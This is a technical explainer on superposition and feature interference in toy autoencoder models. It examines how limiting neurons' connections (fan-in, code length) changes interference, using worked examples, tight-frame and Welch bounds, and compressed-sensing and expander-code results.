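# How Limited Connectivity Affects Feature Interference: Arguments from Toy Models

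## What are superposition and interference, and what does capping connections mean?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives over its incoming connections by a weight set during training, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. To understand a trained network, researchers look for its features, which are the properties of the input that it represents, such as whether a text is in French or a picture contains a dog. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, which makes a network harder to understand than if each feature had its own neuron.

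One explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents its features as overlapping directions in the space of its neurons' activations. This lets it represent more features than it has neurons. The drawback is interference, which means that an active feature disturbs the readings of the features that overlap with it.

Whether this sharing depends on neurons having many connections became a practical question when researchers began training networks with few connections per neuron. They hoped this would produce clearer circuits, which are small groups of neurons and connections that carry out one recognisable task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a language model's weights to zero because they expected this to make the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

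### The toy autoencoder

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the small model that much of the later theory starts from. It is an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and is trained to reproduce it. "Feature" is hard to define in a real network. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. The toy model avoids this problem because the experimenter supplies the features directly as the input.

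Let f be a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. The encoder is a matrix W with one row for each of the m neurons and one column for each of the n features, and it produces the neurons' activations h:

h = Wf

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so h is simply the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by its feature's value. The readout uses the same matrix turned on its side, adds an adjustable constant b (the bias) to each output, and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

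f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between f̂ and f small. Before the ReLU, the reading of feature i is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal, and the sum in the middle is the interference. The numbers wᵢ · wⱼ in that sum are the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, a table with one row and one column per feature. Each entry wᵢ · wⱼ causes interference only on inputs where feature j is active.

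A perfect readout would need WᵀW to have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. With more features than neurons this is impossible, since the rank of WᵀW cannot exceed m. Either the network drops some features or some of the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues defined superposition as the case in which WᵀW has no inverse, but a network that merely drops a feature also meets that condition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a stricter definition, with two requirements: the directions overlap, and a single decoder can still read every one of the features back to within a stated tolerance. (Since it concerns directions, it also leaves out neurons that look polysemantic only because of a rotation of the axes.)

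Elhage and colleagues point out that in the same model with a purely linear readout, representing more features than dimensions never helps. With the ReLU, it can help when only one feature is active, because negative overlaps make the other outputs negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, their correct value. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane at 120° to each other. If one feature has value t and the others are zero, the raw readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU recovers the input exactly. If all three features are active with equal values, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

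Whether storing extra features is worth the interference depends on how often features are active together. Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of unequal importance, with two hidden dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the model stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

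The toy autoencoder only stores features. Computation in superposition is a separate task, in which a layer computes more new functions of its inputs than it has neurons. A limit on connections could affect this task differently, because a neuron cannot combine inputs it does not receive.

### Two features on one neuron

The smallest case has two features, f₁ and f₂, and one neuron. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If both are stored, with W = [1, −1], the neuron's activation is h = f₁ − f₂ and the off-diagonal entry of WᵀW is −1. With zero bias, the readout is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. The alternative is to drop the second feature, with W = [1, 0], and always report it as absent.

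| Input (f₁, f₂) | Probability | Shared neuron: h and readout | Squared error, shared | Squared error, second feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0, read as (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1, read as (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1, read as (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0, read as (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Weighting the errors by their probabilities gives an expected error of p for dropping a feature and 2p² for keeping both, so sharing gives the smaller error whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1 the expected errors are 0.1 and 0.02; at p = 0.01 they are 0.01 and 0.0002. Packing another feature onto the same neurons is "profitable" if the expected error from interference is smaller than the expected error from leaving the feature out.

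The threshold of 1/2 depends on these particular readouts. Shi and colleagues note that a decoder does better on a dropped feature if it reports the feature's average value instead of zero. The toy autoencoder can do this with its bias. The error from dropping a feature then falls to p(1 − p), and the shared code above has a lower error only for p below 1/3. The choice of readout for the shared code matters even more. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The remaining error totals p(1 − p), the same as for dropping one feature and reporting its average, so a linear readout gains nothing from sharing at any p.

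Trained models behave much as this arithmetic suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension, ten for each of many combinations of feature sparsity and relative importance. As sparsity and importance varied, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring one feature and storing the two in opposite directions. The candidate solution with the lowest loss, calculated from closed-form formulas, changes in a matching way.

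In wider layers, the gain from overlap can be much larger. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds for a close variant of the toy model that has no bias, lets features take positive and negative values symmetrically, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power. They measured how much a code reduces the squared error compared with a network that outputs only zeros. Without overlap, the reduction is at most of order p·m. With a cubic readout, more than m³ features, and p below roughly 1/m³, the best overlapping codes achieve a reduction of order p·m³. For more common features, their upper and lower bounds do not match. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, and it places no limit on how many entries of W may be non-zero.

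### Three meanings of "sparse"

The discussion so far has relied on feature sparsity, a property of the data that describes how rarely each feature is active and is measured by p. Weight sparsity is a property of the network and means that most entries in its weight matrices are zero. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. The two kinds of sparsity can vary independently, since rare features can pass through a matrix with no zeros, and a network with very few connections can process features that are active all the time. Feature sparsity lets features share a neuron with little interference, while weight sparsity limits the ways in which they can share.

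A third sense is activation sparsity, meaning that few neurons are active on any one input. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model in which only the 8 most active of a layer's 8,192 neurons keep their values and the rest are set to zero. They did not cap the number of weights. They distinguish this constraint from the weight sparsity of Gao and colleagues, who also applied mild activation sparsity by letting one activation in four be non-zero. Mixture-of-experts models switch on only some blocks of neurons for each input, but they are weight-dense in Gao and colleagues' terminology because almost all of their weights are non-zero.

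### Fan-in, fan-out and code length

Three counts describe how densely a layer is connected. A neuron's fan-in r is the number of non-zero connections into it. In the one-layer model, this is the number of features that feed into the neuron, or the number of non-zero entries in its row of W. A neuron's fan-out q is the number of non-zero connections out of it. A feature's code length s is the number of neurons it is spread over, or the number of non-zero entries in its column of W.

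Here is an encoder with four neurons and eight features, in which a dot stands for zero:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ | f₇ | f₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +1 | +1 | · | · | · | · | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | · | · | · | · |
| Neuron 3 | · | · | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | · | · |
| Neuron 4 | · | · | · | · | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Every row has four non-zero entries and every column has two, so r = 4 and s = 2. All four neurons are polysemantic. The toy autoencoder uses the same matrix to produce its outputs, so each neuron writes to exactly the outputs whose features it reads, and q = r. In a network with separate input and output weights, q and r can differ, and a cap may apply to only one of them.

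One can count the non-zero entries by columns, which gives n·s, or by rows, which gives m·r. Both counts must give the same total:

n·s = m·r, and therefore n/m = r/s

In the example, 8 × 2 = 4 × 4 = 16, and n/m = 4/2 = 2. If fan-in or code length varies, the identity still holds exactly for their averages. Coding theorists use the same count for the sparse matrices behind low-density parity-check codes, a family of error-correcting codes. *Error Correction Capability of Column-Weight-Three LDPC Codes* (2007) describes regular codes with n columns of weight γ and nγ/ρ rows of weight ρ.

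The left-hand side, n/m, is the packing ratio, the number of features per neuron, provided that the readout can recover all of them. A ratio above 1 requires the average fan-in to exceed the average code length, but the fan-in need not be large. Four neurons can also hold eight features as four copies of the [1, −1] pair, with r = 2 and s = 1, which again gives a packing ratio of 2. The interference differs, because each feature in the paired code overlaps completely with one other, while each feature in the table's code overlaps with four others at half strength once the columns are scaled to length one.

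Counting alone does not determine which codes are usable. With r = 3 and s = 1, the identity allows three features per neuron, but two of the three must have the same sign on that neuron, so in the toy autoencoder activating either one also raises the reading of the other. A longer code can give such features different combinations of neurons, but it also lowers r/s at a given fan-in.

### Three ways to compare

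A cap on connections limits r, q or both. Its effect on superposition depends on what else stays the same, and the literature makes three different comparisons. Suppose that the encoder in the table must manage with a fan-in of 2 instead of 4:

| Fixed quantity | Layer after the cap | Features, if each keeps a code length of 2 | Packing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 4 neurons, 8 connections | 4 | 1 |
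| Number of non-zero connections | 8 neurons, 16 connections | 8 | 1 |
| Error | As many neurons and connections as the tolerance demands | 8 | Depends on interference |

Because n = mr/s, lowering the fan-in at fixed width means fewer features or shorter codes. The four neurons could keep all eight features after the cap only by cutting each feature's code to a single neuron. Gao and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they remove connections from a model while keeping its total parameter count, including zeros, constant.

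At a fixed number N of non-zero connections, N = n·s, so the number of features, n = N/s, does not depend on the width. Spreading the same connections over more neurons lowers the fan-in and the packing ratio but leaves room for just as many features of a given code length. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies this case by splitting each neuron into several and dividing its inputs among them. Elhage and colleagues had already raised concerns about the choice between these two comparisons. They wrote that superposition helps, potentially a lot, when the number of neurons is fixed, but that the more basic limit on a network is the amount of arithmetic it performs. Under that limit, they wrote, it is much less clear that superposition is the best strategy.

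In the fixed-error comparison, researchers set how accurately the network must recover its features and measure how many neurons or connections it needs. Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained language model, so there they use the model's overall prediction loss instead. Gao and colleagues, for example, compare sparse and dense models with similar loss. For toy models, Shi and colleagues define a "packing degree" as the number of overlapping features per dimension that one decoder of a given type can recover with an error no greater than a stated share of their variance. For the two rare features on one neuron, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU readout and 0 with a linear readout and any tolerance below one half, although the two connections are the same in both cases.

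## Does a cap on connections increase interference between stored features?

If we consider only storage, a cap of r incoming connections per neuron limits a layer with a fixed width of m neurons to mr features, because every stored feature needs at least one connection. Up to that limit, the cap doesn't necessarily increase the total overlap between the features' directions. But it can force that total into a few large overlaps, and a ReLU readout performs much worse with those than with many small ones.

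### The least possible overlap

Scale every feature direction to length one, so that wᵢ · wⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. With more features than neurons, the squared overlaps then have a minimum total that no arrangement can beat. Shi and colleagues give the standard proof. The matrix WᵀW has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them differ from zero, because the matrix has rank at most m. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all m eigenvalues equal n/m and is then n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves

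Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. A code reaches the minimum exactly when the rows of W are at right angles to each other and have equal length. Mathematicians call such a code a tight frame.

The same argument limits the worst pair. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average one, so

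max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which approaches 1/√m when features greatly outnumber neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that a code meets the bound only if it is a tight frame in which all pairs overlap by the same amount. The three directions at 120° meet it, since every overlap is −1/2 and the bound on the size of the overlap for n = 3 and m = 2 is 1/2.

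Both bounds describe the toy autoencoder's readout, which reuses the encoder's weights. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that a separate linear readout that reads every feature at full strength has the same minimum total squared cross-talk, where cross-talk is the amount that features add to each other's readings. A readout can still lower its squared error by reading every feature too weakly, which shrinks the cross-talk along with the signal. For uncorrelated features of equal variance σ², Shi and colleagues put the lowest possible error at σ²n(n − m)/m with the encoder's own weights and at σ²(n − m) with the best separate linear readout, both of which a tight frame reaches.

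### One connection per feature

Now give every feature a single connection, with weight +1 or −1, and let every neuron read exactly r features, so that n = mr. The following count is a derivation made here. Two features on the same neuron have an overlap of +1 or −1, and two features on different neurons have none. Each neuron contributes r(r − 1) ordered pairs, so the total squared overlap is

m · r(r − 1)

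Putting n = mr into the lower bound gives mr(mr − m)/m, which is also m · r(r − 1). The code with the fewest possible connections therefore has the least possible total overlap, for any r and any choice of signs. (The match is exact only if n is a multiple of m. Three features on two neurons give a total of 2, against a minimum of 1.5.)

Borobia and colleagues describe the same kind of code as repeated copies of one set of perpendicular axes. They use it as a warning, because it reaches the minimum exactly even though no readout can distinguish two features that share a direction.

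With a linear readout, the cap does not increase the average error. The one-connection code is a tight frame, so for uncorrelated features of equal variance its squared error equals that of the best densely connected code of the same size. But storing extra features has no benefit with a linear readout, so the codes have to be compared using a ReLU.

### Few large overlaps or many small ones

With 28 features and seven neurons, the minimum total interference is 28 × 21/7 = 84, or 3 per feature. The one-connection code reaches this minimum because each neuron reads four features, so each feature overlaps completely with three others.

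Three connections per feature are enough to spread the same total squared overlap as evenly as possible. A code that does this, worked out here for the toy autoencoder, uses a standard combinatorial design called the Fano plane. It groups the seven neurons into seven triples so that any two triples share exactly one neuron. Each triple carries four features, with weights of size 1/√3 and the sign patterns + + +, + + −, + − + and − + +. Two features on the same triple agree in sign on either two neurons or one, so their overlap is +1/3 or −1/3. Two features on different triples share one neuron, so their overlap is also +1/3 or −1/3. Each feature therefore has 27 squared overlaps of 1/9, which add up to 3 as before. The Welch bound for 28 features in seven neurons is also 1/3, so no code, sparse or dense, can reduce the size of the largest overlap further. The code length is 3 and the fan-in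 is 12.

Suppose the features are binary and one of them is active. In the spread-out code, the active feature has a raw reading of 1, and every other feature has a reading of +1/3 or −1/3. Multiplying the readings by 3/2, subtracting 1/2 and applying a ReLU gives 1 for the active feature and 0 for the others. The toy autoencoder can do this by scaling up W and setting its bias to −1/2. In the one-connection code, the active feature shares its neuron with three others. If two of the four have each sign, one of those three has the same reading as the active feature, so no bias can separate the two. The spread-out code therefore recovers all 28 features and the one-connection code does not, even though both have a total squared overlap of 84.

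A fan-in cap of 12 permits the spread-out code. A cap of 4 allows only 28 connections for 28 features, so each feature must use a single neuron. Even the spread-out code is reliable only when one feature is active at a time. When two are active, the readout for an active feature can be as low as 2/3 and the readout for an inactive feature can be as high as 2/3, so no single threshold always separates active features from inactive ones.

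Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove general results of this kind for binary features and the toy autoencoder's ReLU readout. If features are active at random, the readout recovers the exact set of active features with high probability when the expected number active is at most of order m/log n. This result requires the code to be nearly a tight frame and have a small worst overlap. If the readout must succeed on every possible combination, the number of features that can be active together falls to order √m for equiangular tight frames and √(m/log n) for random Gaussian codes. The one-connection code is a perfectly tight frame, but once a neuron has two features, the code's worst overlap is 1, the largest possible value.

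### A third feature on one neuron

Two rare features of opposite sign can share one neuron with a net benefit, but a third must have the same sign as one of them. The following calculation is this report's own and assumes binary features that are each active with a small probability p, weights of equal size, and a code length of one.

Let the neuron compute h = f₁ − f₂ + f₃. To first order in p, only inputs with a single active feature matter. The input with only f₁ active and the input with only f₃ active both give h = 1, so any readout must produce the same pair of outputs for both, say u for f₁ and v for f₃. Each input has a probability of about p, which makes the expected squared error

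p[(1 − u)² + v²] + p[u² + (1 − v)²]

The error is smallest at u = v = 1/2, where it equals p. A ReLU with a bias of −1/2 on these two outputs achieves this minimum. Leaving f₃ out and always reporting it as absent also gives an error of p, so storing it does not reduce the error. With zero bias, the readout outputs 1 for both features whenever either is active, so the error is 2p, which is worse than leaving f₃ out.

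Higher-order terms make storing the third feature slightly harmful. With the best possible readout, which outputs each feature's expected value given h, the summed error for all three features at p = 0.1 is 0.118 if the neuron stores all of them. The error is 0.110 if the neuron stores only two and the readout outputs the third feature's average value.

The argument extends to any number t of features with the same sign. The best first-order output is 1/t for each, and the error is (t − 1)p, the same as keeping one feature and dropping the rest. At code length one, a fan-in of two is therefore useful, with one feature for each sign, but a larger fan-in does not help unless the codes are also longer.

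Unequal weights weaken this conclusion a little. If f₃ has weight 2 and f₁ has weight 1, then h = 2 identifies f₃, and a separately trained readout can recover it exactly with ReLU(h − 1). The readout still cannot recover f₁ exactly, because a single ReLU that rises between h = 0 and h = 1 keeps rising up to h = 2. Its best outputs for f₁ are 1/5 at h = 1 and 2/5 at h = 2, and the total error is 0.8p instead of p. This gain depends on features being fully on or off, since a half-active f₃ would give h = 1, the same as a fully active f₁.

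The limit is stricter if the neuron itself has a ReLU. An input with only f₂ active then gives h = 0, the same as an empty input, so the neuron can't represent even a second feature. At code length one, storing more than one feature per neuron therefore has no benefit.

### Rotation changes connections but not overlaps

The toy autoencoder's narrow layer has no ReLU, so the axes of its neurons are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying W by any rotation matrix O leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The rotation preserves every overlap, every reading and both bounds. But it can greatly change the number of non-zero weights, which is what a connection cap restricts.

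Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference between polysemanticity and superposition with two features on two neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, rotating the features' directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular. The neurons are then polysemantic without superposition. Capping the fan-in at one would force the model back to one feature per neuron, and interference would be zero both before and after the cap.

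The same thing can happen when there is superposition. Suppose that four neurons hold eight features as four opposite pairs, one pair to a neuron. A 4 × 4 rotation whose entries are all +1/2 or −1/2 would mix the neurons, so that each neuron reads all eight features and each feature spreads over four neurons. A fan-in cap of two rules out the mixed version but permits the original. Imposing the cap would therefore reduce the number of features read by each neuron from eight to two. It would remove only the polysemanticity that came from the rotation, because the layer would still store eight features in four neurons with exactly the same overlaps.

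But rotation alone cannot make most codes sparse. A rotation of m neurons has m(m − 1)/2 adjustable angles, so for a code without special structure, it can set only about that many of the mn weights to zero. With four features per neuron, that is less than one weight in eight. So whether a layer can meet a tight cap without changing its geometry depends on the geometry that training produces.

### The shapes that training finds

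In the trained toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the geometry often does have the right structure. They trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and varied how rare the features were. Many features settled into small groups, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others. To describe the groups, they defined a feature's dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

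where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes j = i. It measures the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature with a dimension of its own has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a geometric shape. The overlaps in the last column are calculated here for the regular shapes.

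| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Features per dimension | Overlaps within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 | Positive and negative |

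Some larger shapes were combinations of these. For instance, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle with a pair perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle had a dimensionality of 2/3 and each in the pair had 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5. Features in different groups do not interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues suggest that training may favour this arrangement because having many features interfere at once could greatly increase the loss.

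Perpendicular groups also suit a connection cap, because a rotation can align them with the neurons so that a group with d dimensions has d neurons of its own. Its features then have codes no longer than d, and its neurons connect only to features in the group. Every shape in the table fits within a code length of 3 and a fan-in of 8, however wide the layer is. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions, where rock, paper and scissors form a triangle and heads and tails form a pair. In the axes used there, only 7 of the 15 weights are non-zero, and the fan-ins are 3, 2 and 2.

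Opposite pairs are the one-connection code with a fan-in of two, and Elhage and colleagues found that models preferred them over a wide range of feature sparsity. Pairs do well because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, and pairs reach that limit. A ReLU cannot remove positive overlaps without a negative bias. A cap of two features per neuron therefore still allows the densest arrangement without positive overlaps, while a cap of one halves the number of features. With more than two features per neuron, as in the pentagon, some positive overlaps are unavoidable, and a tight cap can then reduce the number of features the layer can store.

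### Where the block structure ends

Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these shapes were at least partly a peculiarity of their toy model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry. Even small changes to the toy model alter the geometry. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large group of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms small shapes. In other models they review, correlated features form clusters and cycles.

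Ivanov and colleagues tested the original model on a larger scale, with 3,200 training runs that used 16 to 512 hidden dimensions and 1,024 features that were absent 0% to 99% of the time. In nearly all of these models, the dimensionalities added up to almost exactly m, the most that m neurons allow. The researchers also proved that if the sum equals m, the features divide into mutually perpendicular clusters, each a tight frame in its own subspace. When features were very rare, which is when superposition helps most, the sum fell slightly short of m, and a few features spread across many of these subspaces.

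Their theorem places no limit on the size of a cluster. The spread-out code for 28 features satisfies the theorem's condition with a single cluster that fills all seven dimensions, and the one-connection code also satisfies it. A sum close to m is therefore compatible with short codes but does not show that they are enough.

Measurements on larger models have a similar limitation. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break down a model's activations into many rarely active features) and 16 from the layers of a language model. For each matrix, they calculated the smallest cross-talk that a full-strength linear readout could achieve and divided it by the theoretical minimum. The ratios ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Random matrices of matching shapes had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a ratio near 1 isn't evidence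 of a learned arrangement. Nor does it show how many connections a code uses, since dense random codes and one-connection codes both reach the minimum or come very close.

Rotation is also unavailable in many of the layers where researchers look for interpretable neurons, because rotating the axes changes what the network computes if each neuron applies its own ReLU. Elhage and colleagues studied a storage model of this kind, with ten features of unequal importance and five neurons. For each level of feature sparsity, they trained 1,000 copies and examined the one with the lowest loss. Each neuron represented one feature when features were active at least half the time, but when they were active at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons. Each feature therefore used two neurons (a code length of 2), and because five neurons form exactly ten pairs, each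 neuron helped represent four features (a fan-in of 4).

If the two weights are positive and equal, each feature in this code overlaps by 1/2 with six others and not at all with the remaining three. The total squared overlap is then 15, above the minimum of 10 for ten features in five dimensions. A one-connection code with two features per neuron would reach the minimum, but the neurons' ReLUs would erase half of its features. The trained network used short codes, which have more total interference but keep the features distinguishable. Elhage and colleagues caution that the hidden ReLU isn't useful in this model and only restricts how the network can store features. When they gave the hidden neurons a bias, the network used it to keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU has no effect.

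## What do compressed-sensing bounds say about sparsely connected encoders?

The toy autoencoder's encoder is an instance of an older problem, compressed sensing, which aims to recover a list f of n numbers from m measurements, where m is much smaller than n. Here the measurements are the activations h = Wf, one per neuron. Recovery is possible if f is k-sparse, meaning at most k of its entries are non-zero. Theorists have worked out how wide a layer must be for different decoders, and in some cases how many non-zero entries W needs. Most results leave out constant factors, so a width "of order k log n" means some fixed multiple of k log n.

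### Widths for different decoders

When there are fewer neurons than features, infinitely many lists f produce the same activations h, so a decoder needs a rule for choosing one. Basis pursuit chooses the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For a suitable W, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse f exactly.

A linear readout needs a much wider layer. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied readouts that estimate each feature by a fixed weighted sum of the neurons. They required every estimate to be within ε of the true value on every k-sparse input with entries between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they proved that a width of order k² log n is enough and that at least order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary.

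Adding up the interference gives a sufficient width. If all feature directions have length one and every two overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features change any reading by less than ε in total. By the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof, random entries of ±1/√m can keep the overlaps this small once m, the number of neurons, exceeds 4k² ln n/ε², where n is the number of features. With k = 10 and ε = 1/2, about 22,100 neurons are enough for a million features, or 45 features per neuron. For 10,000 features the bound is about 14,700 neurons, more than one per feature, so the proof does not guarantee that superposition is possible at that size.

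A lower bound on the width is harder to prove because the readout may use different directions from the encoder. Garg and colleagues showed that in a layer that is too narrow, any large enough group of features contains two that interfere by more than ε/k. A theorem from graph theory then implies that some feature receives this much interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so activating those k features together shifts the first feature's reading by more than ε.

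Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't reduce the order of the necessary width, at least for binary features and k below √n. This result is compatible with the clear advantage of ReLU readouts in the small models, because the two comparisons measure error differently. In the spread-out code for 28 features, the squared errors of a linear readout add up to a poor reconstruction, even though no single reading is off by more than 1/3. A ReLU can remove such small errors, but it can't help if a feature's reading is sometimes higher when the feature is inactive than when it is active.

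A single network layer can compute the linear readout and its ReLU version, but basis pursuit requires solving an optimisation problem with n variables for every input. Several layers could approximate the solution step by step. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) introduced a sparse autoencoder that refines its feature estimates over repeated learned steps, and reported better recovery than linear readouts allow. Garg and colleagues left the capacity of two-layer readouts an open question.

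### Expander codes

The standard proofs for basis pursuit use dense matrices, in which every neuron reads every feature (s = m and r = n). Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Combining geometry and combinatorics* (2008) that far fewer connections are enough. Their matrices contain only zeros and ones, with s ones in each column.

The compressed-sensing bounds require the connections to satisfy a condition called expansion. The encoder is a (k, ε)-expander if, for every j up to k, the s·j connections of any j features reach at least (1 − ε)s·j different neurons. At most a fraction ε of the connections then land on a neuron that the set already uses. Random connections can achieve this with a code length of order log(n/k)/ε and a width of order k log(n/k)/ε².

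Berinde and colleagues proved that basis pursuit recovers k-sparse inputs exactly from any such encoder if the expansion holds for sets of up to 2k features and ε is below 1/6. If an input also has small values outside its k largest entries, the total absolute error is at most a constant times the sum of those values. They also tested random sparse matrices with n = 200 and s = 8, running 50 trials for each of 1,600 combinations of width and number of active features. Recovery succeeded in about the same range as theory predicts for dense Gaussian matrices.

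Since n/m = r/s, an expander code has fan-in r = ns/m, which is of order εn/k. Capping connections can therefore reduce the fan-in from n to a fraction of n/k while the width stays of the same order. Each neuron then receives input from less than one active feature on average.

This result depends on the decoder. Besides basis pursuit, Berinde and colleagues describe a faster method that needs about log n times as many measurements. It assigns a feature a value if at least half of the feature's neurons indicate that value, then subtracts the result and repeats. Each round at least halves the number of wrong entries. Neither basis pursuit nor this faster method is a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

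### Preserving sums and preserving lengths

Many proofs in compressed sensing rely on the restricted isometry property (RIP). A matrix has this property for k-sparse inputs, with distortion δ, if

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for every k-sparse f. In other words, the encoder almost preserves the Euclidean length of sparse inputs. Expander codes instead almost preserve the sum of absolute values, up to a fixed scale. *Efficient and Robust Compressed Sensing using High-Quality Expander Graphs* (2008) describes this as preserving the Manhattan distance between sparse signals.

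An encoder can have one of these two properties and be far from having the other. Suppose 100 features are active with value 1, each with a code length of 10, and they all connect to one common neuron but share no others. Their 1,000 connections reach 901 neurons, which satisfies the expansion condition for ε = 0.1. With weights of 1, the common neuron has an activation of 100 and the other 900 neurons each have an activation of 1. The activations sum to 1,000, exactly ten times the sum of the inputs. But with weights of 1/√10, the squared length of the activations is 1,090, compared with 100 for the input.

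A decoder that uses sparsity can still work here, because 900 neurons each carry the value of a single feature. But a linear readout along the features' own directions fails, because an inactive feature connected to the common neuron gets a reading of 100/10 = 10 from that neuron alone, while an active feature would have a reading of 1 if it shared no neurons.

Berinde and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Chandar that sparse 0/1 matrices need at least order k² rows to have the RIP. Their own result of order k log(n/k) is consistent with this because their matrices have the Manhattan version of the property.

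The RIP also limits how far fan-in can fall. The following argument, worked out here, holds for weights of any size and sign. Take a neuron with at most k connections, and set each feature it reads to the value of the corresponding weight. If S is the sum of the neuron's squared weights, then its activation is S and the squared length of the input is also S. The RIP therefore requires S² ≤ (1 + δ)S, or S ≤ 1 + δ. If every neuron has at most k connections, the squared weights of the whole layer add up to at most m(1 + δ). They must also add up to at least n(1 − δ), because the RIP applies to each feature on its own. Together these give

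n/m ≤ (1 + δ)/(1 − δ)

For δ = 0.1, this allows at most 1.22 features per neuron. If the cap r is larger than k, the same argument applied to each neuron's k largest weights gives n/m ≤ (r/k) · (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). Packing ten features per neuron with a small distortion therefore requires a fan-in of at least about 10 times k.

At the narrowest possible width, the requirement is much stronger. Nelson and Nguyễn (2012), in *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps*, proved that if a matrix has the RIP with a small constant distortion and only order k log(n/k) rows, its columns must also have at least order k log(n/k) non-zero entries. Each feature must then connect to a constant share of the neurons, and the average neuron must read a constant share of all the features. Making the layer wider helps slowly, because the required code length only falls by a factor of log(m/(k log(n/k))).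 (The theorem assumes m < n/(64 log³ n). It could not hold up to m = n, where one neuron per feature works with s = 1.)

### Connections needed for small overlaps

A linear readout needs small overlaps between features, which is a weaker requirement than the RIP at the narrowest width. Sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss transforms can provide these small overlaps. A Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform is a random matrix that preserves the length of any given vector to within a factor of 1 ± ε, except with a small failure probability δ. The necessary width is of order ε⁻² log(1/δ). Kane and Nelson (2010), in *Sparser Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, achieved this width with only order ε⁻¹ log(1/δ) non-zero entries per column, so each feature connects to a fraction of order ε of the neurons.

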